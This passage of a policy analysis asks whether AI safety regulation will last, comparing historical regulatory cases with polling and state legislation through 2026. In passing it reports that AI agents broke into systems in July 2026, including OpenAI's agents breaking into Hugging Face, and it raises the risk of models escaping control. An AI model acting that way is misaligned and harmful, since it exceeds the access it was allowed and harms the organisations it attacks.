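An estimate of persistence alone would have been 80 per cent, but it would have included much that would have happened anyway. In smaller samples, Freitas-Groff found a similar pattern for laws passed by legislatures, though bills that failed in Congress often passed later in a weaker form. After California's SB 1047 failed, a weaker version passed a year later.

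Freitas-Groff thinks policies persist mainly because people stop paying attention to them. Policies that affected more people directly, or received more news coverage before the vote, were less persistent. That makes his average too optimistic for AI, which is becoming more prominent in politics. Some states also protect the results of referendums. California legislators generally cannot repeal a voter initiative without asking the voters again, but they can amend SB 53 without a public vote.

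Three-quarters of executive orders also remain on the books, so the raw percentages do not show that statutes outlast orders. Many of those orders are routine or have already served their purpose, so no one bothers to revoke them. Thrower still considers orders less durable than laws or regulations, and there is good reason to agree on contested subjects, because the procedure for revoking an order is simpler.

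### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms. Some feared that a common gut bacterium carrying genes from a tumour virus could escape from a laboratory and cause cancer. In July 1974 eleven scientists led by Paul Berg of Stanford asked their colleagues to put off certain experiments. The following February, about 140 people met at Asilomar in California and agreed on conditions for resuming most of the work.

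The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of biomedical research, issued guidelines based on these conditions in June 1976. Riskier experiments required more secure laboratories, and some experiments also required weakened bacteria that could hardly survive outside the laboratory. NIH banned a few kinds of experiment. Researchers with NIH funding had to follow the guidelines, and companies followed them voluntarily.

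For a time, stricter rules looked likely. Cambridge, Massachusetts, home of Harvard and MIT, halted the riskier research for several months and then passed its own ordinance in 1977. Members of Congress introduced more than a dozen bills, but scientists lobbied against them and none became law.

Meanwhile, the evidence was becoming more reassuring. Specialists who met in 1977 concluded that the standard laboratory strain of the bacterium was very unlikely to cause an epidemic. Government scientists then exposed mice to bacteria carrying the DNA of a mouse tumour virus, and found the bacteria far less infectious than the virus. NIH loosened the guidelines in 1978 and several times in the following years, until most experiments needed little special containment.

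Some critics thought biologists had too much influence over the rules for their own work, but NIH kept the rules in place. Local biosafety committees continued to review experiments, and in 2024 NIH revised the guidelines to cover gene drives, a technique for spreading a gene through a wild population. The guidelines were weaker than a statute, but by then they had lasted 48 years, partly because NIH could relax them without going to Congress. NIH also had leverage that AI regulators lack, because the leading laboratories depended on its grants.

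### Nuclear power

The Atomic Energy Commission both promoted civilian nuclear power and regulated its safety. By the early 1970s many critics thought one agency could not do both jobs honestly. Congress abolished the commission in 1974 and gave the regulatory work to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which opened in January 1975.

On 28 March 1979 a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. Operators misread what was happening and reduced the flow of emergency cooling water, and part of the reactor core melted. A presidential commission criticised the company, the training of operators and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The NRC issued no new operating licences for most of a year, then required changes to control rooms, training and emergency plans. The industry also set up its own inspection body, because another accident at any plant would have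 hurt every company.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission approved no new power reactor construction between 1979 and 2012. Tighter regulation was only part of the reason. Electricity demand had been growing more slowly than utilities expected, construction costs were rising, and utilities had begun cancelling orders before the 1979 Three Mile Island accident.

The later easing was gradual. In 1989 the NRC created a single licence for building and operating a reactor, and in the 1990s it began to base more of its requirements on estimates of risk. In 2024 Congress passed the ADVANCE Act, which required the NRC to regulate without unnecessarily limiting the use of nuclear energy. In May 2025 Trump ordered the NRC to rewrite its rules and to decide on applications for new reactors within 18 months. Supporters of these changes wanted more low-carbon power and more electricity to meet growing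 demand.

Companies still need a licence to run a power reactor, despite half a century of changes in how strictly the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) applies that requirement. Congress has never returned the NRC's work to an agency that promotes the industry. The NRC also recovers most of its budget from fees on the companies it regulates, so cutting that budget would save taxpayers little. Federal law has no comparable licensing requirement for AI.

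### Net neutrality

Net neutrality is the principle that internet providers should not block or slow lawful traffic, or charge websites for faster delivery. For most of the dispute over it, its legal basis has depended on whether broadband counts as a "telecommunications service" under a 1934 law. If it does, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) can regulate providers much as it regulates telephone companies. It has far less power over them if broadband is an "information service".

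| Date | Decision |
|---|---|
| December 2010 | The FCC adopts rules without reclassifying broadband |
| January 2014 | A federal appeals court strikes down most of them |
| February 2015 | The FCC reclassifies broadband and adopts stronger rules, 3 votes to 2 |
| December 2017 | The FCC repeals them, 3 votes to 2 |
| April 2024 | The FCC restores them, 3 votes to 2 |
| January 2025 | A federal appeals court strikes them down |

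The president's party normally holds three of the five seats on the FCC, so each change of party in the White House made a reversal likely. Congress could have settled the matter by statute. In 2018 the Senate voted to undo the repeal of the net neutrality rules, and in 2019 the House passed a bill to restore them, but neither measure passed the other chamber.

California passed its own net neutrality law in September 2018. The Justice Department sued on the day the governor signed it, and internet providers sued soon afterwards. The FCC had claimed in its repeal of the federal rules that no state could adopt such rules, but a federal appeals court rejected that claim in 2019. It reasoned that an agency without authority to regulate a subject also lacks the power to preempt state law on it. The Justice Department dropped its lawsuit in 2021 after Biden took office, and another appeals court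 ruled against the providers in January 2022. The same reasoning could undermine the Federal Trade Commission's proposed statement on state AI laws if judges find that Congress gave the agency no authority over the subject.

California's law also affected people elsewhere. In 2021 AT&T ended a service that let companies pay for their customers' mobile data. It ended the service nationwide, explaining that the internet does not recognise state borders. Frontier developers will probably also respond to state AI laws by making changes nationwide.

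### The Office of Technology Assessment

Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment in 1972 to give members independent advice on technical subjects. Six senators and six representatives oversaw it, with equal numbers from each party. Over 23 years its staff produced about 750 reports on subjects from acid rain to missile defence.

Republicans won both chambers in 1994 after promising to shrink government, and they wanted to start with Congress itself. Congress's Office of Technology Assessment cost a little over $20 million a year. Its critics said its reports took too long to be useful and that other congressional agencies could do the work. Some conservatives also resented the office for casting doubt on Reagan's missile defence plan in a 1980s study. Congress cut off its funding, and the office closed in September 1995.

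Congress never repealed the 1972 law, so the office still legally exists and could reopen if Congress funded it, but several attempts to restore its funding have failed. An AI testing centre with its own statute would face the same risk of losing its funding.

Other bodies did some of this work. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, began producing technology assessments in 2002 and set up a larger science and technology team in 2019. Several European parliaments had created offices partly modelled on the American one, and some of these outlived it. But Congress had no dedicated technology office while the internet became a mass medium or when ChatGPT appeared.

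### Interests that defend a reform

In *Reforms at Risk*, Patashnik argues that reforms last when they break up the arrangement of agencies, committees and interest groups behind the old policy and change the politics around it. Airline deregulation is one of his examples. After 1978, airlines reorganised their routes, new companies entered the market, and Congress abolished the board that had set fares. Restoring the old system would have meant rebuilding it against the wishes of companies that had invested in the new one. In 1996, by contrast, Congress set out to phase down farm subsidies but left the farm lobby and the agriculture committees in place. When crop prices fell, Congress began making large payments again.

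Kelman (2008) notes in *Kelman: How to sustain reforms*, a column on Patashnik's book, that the reforms Patashnik studied benefit the general public and usually lack powerful groups behind them. Most AI safety rules fit that description. Their main benefit is preventing accidents, so nobody can point to a specific benefit they would lose if the rules were repealed.

Medicare, the American health insurance programme for older people, is the opposite case. According to Patashnik and Zelizer, President Johnson was confident that its beneficiaries would mobilise to protect it, and they did. But a policy can also create opponents, so Patashnik and Weaver (2020), in *Policy Analysis and Political Sustainability*, want analysts to check for both effects before recommending a design. They apply their checklist to the Affordable Care Act of 2010, which Republicans failed to repeal in 2017, when millions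 of people had insurance through it. Later that year, however, Republicans removed the law's tax penalty for going without insurance.

Even an executive order can sometimes start this process. *Persistent unilateral action*, a mathematical model of how presidents and interest groups respond to each other, suggests that a group too weak to win in Congress may need a sympathetic president to act first. If the action strengthens the group or reduces opposition, the policy can outlast the president. Biden's AI order had little time to have either effect.

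Freitas-Groff found no evidence that policies build their own support over time, which counts against Patashnik's argument. But the two may be describing different policies. Most of the state measures Freitas-Groff studied probably survived because nobody cared enough to repeal them, while Patashnik chose reforms that organised groups wanted to undo. Rules on frontier models are closer to Patashnik's cases, because a well-funded network of political committees already opposes them.

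Some AI rules could give companies a reason to defend them. The yearly audits in Illinois, for example, will give auditing firms a commercial interest in preserving the law. A developer that has paid for audits may also want its rivals to pay. But an auditor's income depends on whether the law exists, and only slightly on how strict it is. These companies might defend the audit requirement without opposing changes that make the audits easier to pass.

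### Whether policy swings like a pendulum

People often compare changes in regulation to a pendulum. A pendulum returns to where it started, and most of these policies did not.

| Case | Before | High point | Later position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | No special rules | Pause on some experiments, then the 1976 guidelines | Looser guidelines and local review |
| Nuclear power | One agency promoted and regulated the industry | New requirements after Three Mile Island | Separate regulator, with pressure for faster licensing |
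| Net neutrality | No enforceable federal rules | Federal rules of 2015 and 2024 | No such federal rules, but a California law |
| Technology advice to Congress | No dedicated office | About 750 reports by 1995 | Office closed, with some of its work done elsewhere |

Net neutrality comes closest to a pattern of repeated adoption and repeal, but the latest reversal will probably be harder to undo. In January 2025 the court decided for itself what the 1934 law meant, after the Supreme Court had ruled the previous year that judges should no longer defer to agencies on such questions. A future Democratic majority on the FCC probably cannot restore the rules without Congress or a different court ruling. The technology office has been closed for longer than it was open.

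A measure's legal form only roughly predicts whether it survives. The technology office lost its funding despite having a statute, while the DNA guidelines are still in use without one of their own. Survival seems to have depended more on whether opponents could get relief without destroying the measure. Biologists got looser rules from NIH, and nuclear companies got simpler licensing from the NRC. Internet providers objected to the classification of broadband itself, so a compromise over details could not satisfy them. SB 53 looks fairly secure by this test, because a company can revise its own framework without seeking the law's repeal.

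The cases also differ in how partisan they were. Neither party made opposition to the DNA guidelines part of its identity, and both parties have supported nuclear licensing. The votes on net neutrality followed party lines, and a new majority that wanted a visible cut eliminated the technology office. California's net neutrality law survived because its opponents in Washington did not control the state.

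Four cases cannot establish any of this. They are well known and have clear turning points, whereas a random sample would include many rules that quietly lapsed and many that nobody challenged. The cases also differ in so many ways that several explanations fit each one.

Time is a more serious problem for the comparison. Utilities take years to build a reactor, so the NRC could withhold licences for months without falling behind the technology. AI companies release several generations of models in that time. Freitas-Groff measured effects over decades, but an AI rule may matter most in its first few years, when federal programmes are most likely to change or end. A rule can also remain in force after its compute threshold no longer covers dangerous models.

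The harms were also easier to see or test in the older cases. It was clear which reactor had failed at Three Mile Island, and biologists could test one of their main fears on mice. The break-ins by AI agents in 2026 were similarly visible, but regulators have no equally simple test for whether a more capable model would escape control. They may have to decide whether to relax a rule before they have the kind of evidence NIH had in 1978.

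## Whether 2023 was an exception or a new baseline

Governments wrote rules for genetic engineering and nuclear power during a few years of alarm about each, and those rules outlasted the alarm. Four years after ChatGPT's release, enough records exist to begin testing whether AI is following the same path. There are three main hypotheses about 2023.

The exception hypothesis is that advocates succeeded because of conditions that cannot recur, such as politicians who had never thought about AI and experts whom nobody yet associated with a political party. The baseline hypothesis is that ChatGPT caused lasting increases in attention to AI and in AI law, which will persist without another shock. The cycle hypothesis is that attention rises with visible events, such as a product launch or an accident, and fades between them.

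| Hypothesis | Attention, 2024–2025 | Law, 2024–2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exception | Falls back towards its 2022 level | Governments repeal much and add little | Incidents win little new support for safety rules |
| Baseline | Stays near its 2023 level | Keeps accumulating | Little change in attention, more law |
| Cycle | Fades | Few new laws once attention has faded | Attention jumps after the July break-ins, and bills follow |

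Attention and law need separate tests, because one can fade while the other grows.

### Two theories of political attention

In 1972 the economist Anthony Downs described an "issue-attention cycle" in five stages. At first only specialists care about a problem, however serious it is. Then dramatic events alarm the public, and people feel confident that society can solve it. Next they realise what a solution would require, including from groups that benefit from the present situation. Interest then declines as people grow discouraged or bored and another issue takes over. In the last stage the problem gets little attention, though interest occasionally revives. Downs thought that problems in this stage still get more attention on average than they did before the alarm, and that the agencies and programmes created at the peak almost always survive. He would therefore expect legal changes made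 at the peak to remain as a new baseline after attention declines.

The political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones explained the quiet periods differently in *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993). In their theory, policy on a subject barely changes for years because a small group of officials, committees and interest groups controls it and shares a favourable view of the subject. Policy then changes in bursts, when opponents spread a less favourable view or take the issue to a different venue, such as a court or a state legislature. Each success attracts more participants, until a new arrangement forms and policy stabilises again. A quiet period in Washington could therefore mean that those in charge are keeping others out, even though the public still cares. When Congress and the White House turned against AI regulation in 2025, its supporters moved to state capitals,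 much as this theory would predict.

### Leicht's case for an exception

Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, argued in *AI Safety Policy Can't Go On Like This* (2025) that the methods of 2023 had stopped working. In 2023 politicians knew they did not understand AI and urgently wanted someone to explain it. Few people could, and many of those who could were worried about catastrophe, so politicians heard the warning along with the explanation. Leicht's main example is Rishi Sunak, whose repeated meetings with such people led to the British institute and the Bletchley summit.

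By 2025 many politicians thought they already understood AI, some of them wrongly, and had less use for a general briefing than when the subject was new to them. The experts also no longer seemed neutral. An aide could find out with one search which side an expert had taken on SB 1047, and Republicans associated AI safety with Biden.

Leicht thought advocates had little else to rely on. Voters approved of safety rules but cared more about other things. Republicans held the cause's association with Democrats against it, yet Democrats had not committed to it firmly enough to make it law when they next won. A cheap, obscure measure can sometimes pass with votes from both parties before anyone makes it a partisan issue, but many safety proposals were too costly for that.

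This account explains convincingly how advocates gained access to leaders in 2023, but it is less convincing about what governments will do without such access. California, New York and Illinois all passed frontier AI laws after the fight over SB 1047 had made the experts' positions public, and in two of those cases industry networks were already organising against regulation.

### Elmore's case for a lasting change

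Holly Elmore, who organises PauseAI US, which campaigns for a halt to advanced AI development, drew the opposite lesson from the same years. In *Overton window shift amnesia* (2026), she recalls that when she began, safety experts in Berkeley told her a pause was almost impossible. They also thought extinction was too "weird" a subject for a mass movement and that voters did not care enough about it.

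Elmore writes that barely three years later, the former Republican presidential candidate Mitt Romney called extinction risk from AI "our highest and most urgent national priority". David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, had wanted to "let the private sector cook", but now endorsed a passage in a newspaper article that called for AI development to stop immediately if the warnings of the companies' own leaders were true. Elmore also reports that the White House had just used export controls to shut off access to Anthropic's Claude Fable model, which she counts as a partial pause.

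Her explanation is that most people judge what is acceptable by the culture around them, and like to think they have always been slightly ahead of it. Once a view becomes ordinary, they forget ever resisting it. She compares this to gay marriage, which almost none of the older people around her supported in 2000. If she is right, a change in opinion is hard to reverse, because few people remember an earlier position to return to.

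But the same forgetting could work in the other direction. Governments that warned of catastrophe at Bletchley in 2023 endorsed a declaration in New Delhi in 2026 that does not mention risk. Elmore's best examples also concern what prominent people are willing to say, which changes more easily than law. A White House that restricts access to a model can lift the restriction just as quickly. Polls are better evidence than these examples of whether public opinion has changed.

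### General concern about AI

Since 2021 the Pew Research Center has asked American adults whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. McClain and Park (2026), in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, give these percentages for "more concerned than excited":

| | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
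|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All adults | 37 | 38 | 52 | 51 | 50 | 52 |
| Ages 18–29 | 31 | 29 | 42 | 39 | 47 | 55 |
| Ages 30–49 | 34 | 34 | 48 | 47 | 48 | 51 |
| Ages 50–64 | 41 | 43 | 59 | 56 | 52 | 47 |
| Ages 65 and over | 43 | 45 | 61 | 59 | 56 | 59 |

Among all adults, concern about AI rose by 14 points between 2022 and 2023 and has since stayed within two points of that level, which favours the view that 2023 set a new baseline. Concern did not fall when Trump revoked Biden's executive order or when the summits dropped safety, so the reversals of 2025 did not reflect a decline in public concern.

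Although the total has been stable, concern has fallen by 12 points since 2023 among people aged 50 to 64 and risen by 13 among those under 30. The fall in the older group looks somewhat like Downs's cycle, while concern in the younger group looks like it is still rising. The latest survey ran from 22 to 28 June 2026, before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, so it can't show how people reacted to that summer's incidents.

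Pew's question covers every use of AI, and fear for jobs seems to account for much of the recent worry. McClain and Park found that 71 per cent of adults expect AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64 per cent in 2024. *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology*, a Gallup report (Saad, 2026), found that the share of workers who worry that technology could make their own job obsolete rose by seven points in a year to 27 per cent. Both measures were still rising in 2026, and none of the three hypotheses predicts a rise between shocks.

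### The priority voters give it

People can worry about AI without ranking it above other problems. Gallup regularly asks Americans to name the country's most important problem in their own words. From April to September 2026, no more than 1 per cent gave an answer that Gallup classed as the advancement of computers or technology, according to its *Most Important Problem*. The category's label does not mention AI, and someone who fears losing a job to AI may be counted under unemployment instead. But if the category captures most of the answers about AI, the share of Americans giving such answers can have risen by at most about one percentage point since 2022.

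AI also ranked low in other surveys. Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026) reports that in April 2026 only 6 per cent of senior congressional staff put AI or data centres among voters' three most important issues, against 93 per cent for inflation and the cost of living. That survey came before the break-ins, but an AP-NORC poll published just before the November election still put the economy and living costs well ahead of AI, according to EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026).

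The November exit poll on AI and data centres does not contradict this, because voters were asked about the subject directly and could call any number of issues important. Elmore's claim that Americans rank "AI danger" above abortion or guns would also have to come from a question asked repeatedly to show a rise since 2023.

The evidence on how much priority voters give AI is closest to the view that 2023 was an exception. ChatGPT made people more worried about AI without making it one of their main reasons to vote. Leicht was therefore right that public support was weak in 2025, and that weakness had not clearly disappeared a year later.

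### State bills introduced and enacted

State legislators have paid AI far more attention than voters' priorities would suggest. Researchers cited by the VCU Wilder School, a public affairs school in Virginia, counted 888 state AI bills from 2019 to 2024, including 132 in 2023 and 470 in 2024. That leaves

888 − 132 − 470 = 286

for the four years before 2023, or about 72 a year. A software trade group's separate count rose from 191 bills to at least 407 in 2024, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Measures Expected at Forefront for State Legislatures in 2025* (2024).

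State legislative activity on AI kept increasing after Washington changed course. *2025 State of State AI Policy*, by the legislative tracking firm MultiState, counted 634 bills and 99 new laws in 2024, then 1,208 bills and 144 laws in 2025. MultiState's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Legislation* puts the 2023 total at fewer than 200 bills. Introducing a bill takes little effort, so the number of bills is more a measure of attention than of lawmaking. It nearly doubled in 2025, while the number of laws grew by less than half. Still, both rose, which contradicts the hypothesis that 2023 was an exception in the states, as well as a simple cycle in which state interest fades as ChatGPT becomes familiar.

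The first half of 2026 was slightly quieter. Brennen (2026), in *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026*, reports a New York University count of AI laws enacted by 1 July of each year:

| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI laws enacted by 1 July | 121 | 109 |
| States that had enacted one | 39 | 29 |

Brennen suggests that federal pressure may have reduced the number of states passing AI laws, but finds no clear sign of it in the pattern of states that held back. About 61 per cent of the states under full Republican control had passed an AI law, against 69 per cent of those under full Democratic control. After allowing for California, which usually legislates late in the year, states with more federal broadband money at stake were not clearly more cautious either. Legislative calendars could account for up to four states in the ten-state drop, because Montana, Nevada, North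 Dakota and Texas hold regular sessions only in odd years. Legislators introduced AI bills in nearly every state that met in 2026, according to Jones (2026), in *CCIA Report Illustrates Expanding State Artificial Intelligence Regulation This Year*.

Federal pressure may have had more effect on which subjects states chose. Trump's December 2025 order said that federal preemption should not cover state rules on child safety and data centres, and states were active in both areas. Fourteen states passed laws on companion chatbots (programs that imitate a friend or partner) by July 2026, compared with two in all of 2025. Meanwhile, states almost stopped considering broad laws against discrimination by algorithms. Texas had drafted one in December 2024 that was similar to Colorado's original act, but the law that took effect in January 2026 is not a general AI law, according to National Law Review's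 *U.S. AI Law* (2026).

The totals are therefore a poor measure of legislation on frontier models. Future of Privacy Forum's *The State of State AI* (2025) counted 210 bills in 42 states in 2025 that could directly or indirectly affect how companies develop and use AI, while MultiState counted 1,208 bills on AI of every kind. Three of the enacted laws were written for frontier developers.

### Budgets and duties in force

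The safety institutes' budgets are also evidence of a new baseline, though not a rising one in the United States. Neither the United States nor Britain had such an institute in 2022. The American one still gets about what Congress allowed it in its first year, and the British one kept its funding after it was renamed. Steady budgets show that the institutes still exist, but they don't show changes in what the institutes are allowed to do, such as the order to the American testers to stop publishing.

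Binding duties are the most direct measure of law. The table covers duties written for the developers of the most capable models:

| December of | Duties in force |
|---|---|
| 2022 | None |
| 2023 | None; Biden has signed his order, but Commerce has not yet asked for reports |
| 2024 | US reporting duty |
| 2025 | EU duties on general-purpose models, which the Commission cannot yet enforce; the US duty has ended |
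| 2026 | EU duties, now enforceable, and California's SB 53 |

New York's law and the first parts of Illinois's will take effect on 1 January 2027. Only one of these duties has been lost so far, and companies now have more binding obligations than at any time during the supposed opening of 2023. Some of the gain depended on accepting weaker terms, since SB 53 requires much less than SB 1047 would have.

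The number of legal duties in force reflects political interest two or three years earlier, so the growth of law in 2025 does not show that politicians were still interested that year. EU negotiators agreed on the rules for models with systemic risk in December 2023, but the duties began to apply only in August 2025, 32 months after ChatGPT's release. In California, almost two years passed between the introduction of SB 1047 and the day SB 53 took effect. With a similar delay, any federal law that results from the incidents of 2026 may not bind companies until 2028, and a fall in interest during 2025 could mean that few new duties take effect in 2027.

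### What 2026 does to the exception hypothesis

No yearly survey like Pew's tracks politicians' attention, but the pattern in Washington best fits a cycle. Interest in safety rules was high in 2023, gave way to attempts to block state laws in 2025, and returned in Congress and the White House in 2026. If the 2023 interest had depended on politicians knowing little about AI and on experts having no political labels, it should not have returned after both conditions had ended.

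A narrower version of the hypothesis may still be true. Trusted experts may no longer be able to persuade leaders in the major capitals by briefing them before they have formed a view, as they did with Sunak. Break-ins, electricity bills and fear for jobs drew attention to AI in 2026, and organised opponents and many rival demands came with that attention. Leicht had allowed for this in 2025 when he wrote that an accident could shift the politics, although he thought it unwise to wait for one because it might be catastrophic or never happen.

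Leicht remained doubtful after the July break-ins. In an August 2026 interview with the newsletter ChinaTalk, he said that hacking still felt "pretty abstract" and that the most frightening failures would probably come without smaller ones to prepare the public. He expected a policy window in 2027, because neither party would want to face another election having done nothing about AI. But he was unsure whether the government's worries about hacking, the populist anger before the midterms and the rapid adoption of AI would merge into one issue or fade separately.

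Two peaks in political interest, in 2023 and 2026, are too few to establish a cycle, and the second is only a few months old. A year without a serious incident would better test whether interest is cyclical or has reached a new baseline. If committees still gave time to frontier safety at the end of that year, their interest would no longer depend on recent alarm.

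## How strategists revised their estimates, and what that did to the balance

Strategists had to keep assigning staff and grants before they could see whether political interest in AI would last through a year without an incident. After each setback or success, some of them publicly changed their advice.

### After the veto and the revocation

Leicht published an early reassessment on 3 December 2024, two months after Newsom vetoed SB 1047 and seven weeks before Trump revoked Biden's order. He doubted that two years of advocacy had made comprehensive safety legislation much more likely to pass by 2028. He concluded that advocates might have done better to build, fund and protect the safety institutes and leave binding rules for later.

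He thought that pushing for early rules had made advocates less credible. To win support for restrictions on a danger that does not exist yet, they have to describe it vividly, and busy officials remember the scenario better than the caveats. Some officials came to see AI-assisted pathogens as a more urgent problem than the evidence justified. When later findings suggested that current models added little to this risk, the advocates who had stressed it looked unreliable. Companies also bear the costs of such rules immediately, while voters may see no benefit for years.

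Leicht also blamed some of the alliances. In Europe, safety advocates mainly wanted the AI Act to cover general-purpose models, but they ended up defending the whole Act alongside groups that many right-wing parties disliked. In California, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA endorsed SB 1047, which made it easier for opponents to claim that the bill's supporters simply wanted less AI. Governments met much less resistance when they founded institutes. Leicht expected the institutes' staff to build a reputation that would give their recommendations weight once the risks became concrete.

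Other advocates thought that waiting would gain nothing. The large technology companies employ enough lobbyists to notice any serious bill, so on this view SB 1047 would have met the same opposition whenever it was introduced. Advocates also learn to lobby mostly by lobbying, and a movement that spends years writing papers will be no better at it when it finally backs a bill.

Events since then have partly supported both sides. Leicht had expected the opponents of SB 1047 to be more effective next time. SB 53 still became law a year after the veto, but without the provisions they had most disliked. The American institute outlasted Biden's order, consistent with Leicht's argument, but it has lost its public voice and still has no statute authorizing it. Leicht also conceded that his advice is less persuasive if dangerous capabilities arrive in a sudden jump, because there may then be no moderate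 accidents to build support for rules.

By the time of the Paris summit in February 2025, governments had lost interest, and the problem was how to be useful to them anyway. Whittlestone recommended several kinds of work at once. Advocates could try to raise interest with better arguments to officials or the public. They could also accept the low interest and look for measures that reduce AI risk while serving a goal the government already has. For example, AI-assisted vaccine development appeals to ministers who want growth, and it would help against engineered pathogens. Preparing for AI-assisted attacks on infrastructure makes sense whatever a minister believes about extreme risks. Whittlestone insisted that such measures really serve the government's goal, since she considered integrity vital in policy advocacy.

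She also wanted advocates to draft rules that had no chance of passing at the time, so that they would be ready if an AI incident revived interest. That is roughly what happened in 2026, when Obernolte and Trahan had a draft before the July break-ins. Her idea of serving a government's existing goals has had more mixed results. The Trump administration kept a testing centre for its own reasons but then decided, also for its own reasons, that the public should not see the results.

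### The proposal to trade away state laws

Safety advocates had grounds for optimism in autumn 2025, after the moratorium's defeat and the signing of SB 53. Leicht, in *A Preemption Deal Worth Making*, thought they were misreading their position. He urged them to make a deal with those who wanted faster AI development, before the midterms if possible. Under the deal, Congress would override a fairly broad range of state AI laws and in return pass narrow but strong federal rules on frontier models. The policy writer Dean Ball had just proposed a similar deal based on making SB 53 federal law. Leicht thought safety groups would need more than that, such as light testing before release.

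He argued that public anger about AI was growing, but that it was about jobs and children, with little attention to frontier models. Unions and child-safety groups had helped defeat the moratorium because it threatened the laws each group cared about most. They had no similar reason to fight for a frontier safety clause, and a clause without powerful defenders is among the first a sponsor will cut to win one more vote. Leading the Future, the spending network opposed to state AI laws, would also threaten the clause. It probably could not stop a popular child-safety bill, but it could get the frontier clause removed from one.

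Leicht also expected both camps to lose influence to politicians less interested in the technology itself. Both camps could use the time they had left to set a minimum standard for frontier safety and a limit on conflicting state laws. He thought even a failed negotiation might persuade industry donors that safety groups were not their worst enemies.

Most of the prominent safety groups kept their broad coalition and held out for better terms. In June 2026, when Obernolte and Trahan published their draft, which included preemption, these groups rejected it forcefully. Americans for Responsible Innovation ran advertisements against Trahan. Leicht writes in *The Flood* that the advertisements linked preemption to murders and school shootings and did not discuss the draft's safety provisions. He admitted that he had liked the draft and that it was probably never going to pass. He worried that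 other lawmakers would see what had happened to Trahan and decide not to try anything new.

So far the terms have improved for those who waited, since by November Trahan was proposing a federal minimum that states could exceed. The summer's break-ins also weaken Leicht's claim that frontier safety had no obvious way to become a more prominent issue. But none of these terms is law, and each concession to the states gives companies less reason to support a bill. If the next Congress passes nothing, the modest deal of 2025 will look better, provided it could have passed.

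### A new forecast for 2026

A few months after proposing the deal, Leicht changed his mind about timing. In autumn 2025 he had expected opportunities for frontier policy to shrink after the midterms. By early 2026, in *The Next Three Phases of AI Politics*, he told readers to prepare for a short window immediately after them. Trump's order against state laws had not produced a federal statute, and Democrats in Congress had little reason to compromise before the election when they could probably get the same law on better terms later. Leicht expected the window to close again around late 2027, when presidential candidates would want to campaign on AI and gain from leaving it unresolved.

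His forecast can be compared with what happened:

| Forecast in early 2026 | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Congress would remain deadlocked until the midterms | Congress had enacted no law on frontier models |
| Little else would happen in AI policy before then | Trump signed an order on testing and an accord with six companies; Illinois passed a frontier law |
| Alex Bores would probably lose his primary in New York | He lost |
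| The election would not make clear what voters want on AI | The main exit poll combined AI with data centres |
| A window would open soon after the new Congress took office | Not yet known |
| Trump would probably sign a law that both parties supported | Not yet known |

He was more accurate about Congress than about the White House and the states. He advised connecting frontier policy to whatever voters were worried about. A child-safety law, for instance, could require testing models for flattery and deception instead of relying on age checks. Such a rule would address faults that may become more dangerous as models improve, and lawmakers could not easily cut it from the bill. But a test designed for conversations with teenagers may reveal little about a model that can attack a power grid.

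Forecasts like this are rare. No survey seems to have asked the same strategists, before and after the reversals, how likely a particular measure was to pass or last. In a February 2026 survey at a summit on existential security, AI safety leaders put advocacy, policy and governance at the top of their priorities. This suggests that the reversals had not driven the field's leaders out of policy, but the survey has no earlier round for comparison, and people can give a task high priority without expecting it to succeed. Claims that "everyone" was too optimistic in 2023 or too gloomy in 2025 therefore rest largely on a few essays by self-selected writers.

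### Keeping options open

Winter and Bullock (2026) made the fullest case for preparing governments before regulating companies in *Radical Optionality*. They argue that AI could transform society within ten years, but that nobody knows what dangers it will bring or how best to control them. Governments will have to oversee AI at some point, and they need years to recruit experts and set up secure ways to handle information. Winter and Bullock therefore recommend that governments avoid heavy rules for now and spend almost without limit on preparation.

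In practice this means requiring reports from developers, followed by audits. Winter and Bullock also want to protect employees who report a serious danger even when their company has broken no law. They want agencies to be able to update the definition of a frontier model, and they contrast this with SB 1047. DeepSeek's R1 would have made that bill's $100 million cost threshold obsolete within months, and California would have needed a new bill to change it.

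Winter and Bullock note that none of the AI companies that would have had to report under Biden's proposed rule objected to the basic idea. But the rule's light burden and the industry's tolerance were not enough to save it once its legal basis was gone.

They also try to persuade people who want much stricter policies. They argue that a treaty against frontier development has no realistic chance in the near future, so its supporters should back preparation in the meantime. A treaty supporter could accept this and still think it inadequate, because preparation helps only if some later government is willing to act on what it has learned.

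The argument about money also has a gap. Winter and Bullock maintain that, given the stakes, a 5 per cent chance of helping would justify a measure's cost many times over. This compares the measure with doing nothing. But people who can test frontier models are scarce, so the measure should be compared with what they would otherwise do, including technical research.

### How much to ask for, and whom to persuade

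Strategists had disagreed about how much to demand well before the reversals. In 2024 some people in AI policy argued for small, achievable measures. They thought that each success makes the next step look modest, while a drastic demand can make everyone connected with it seem unreasonable. One of their examples was the reporting duty in Biden's order. Once an office had legal authority and staff used to handling developers' reports, a later government could simply extend its powers.

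Critics answered that a small request has no great advantage, because Congress passes so few laws that the ones it passes tend to be large. In their experience, officials complained about visitors who were ignorant, rude or had nothing specific to ask for, but rarely about radical ideas. Some also doubted that there was time for small steps.

Trump ended the reporting duty before anyone could build on it. Small gains did accumulate in the states, where New York and Illinois started from California's SB 53 and added to it. A small measure is a good foundation only if its opponents can't remove it on their own, and no president could remove SB 53 alone. Bold demands have not become law anywhere. Sanders's bill to pause advanced AI development may make Trahan's bill look moderate, or it may help opponents portray both as extreme, and there is little evidence on which effect is stronger.

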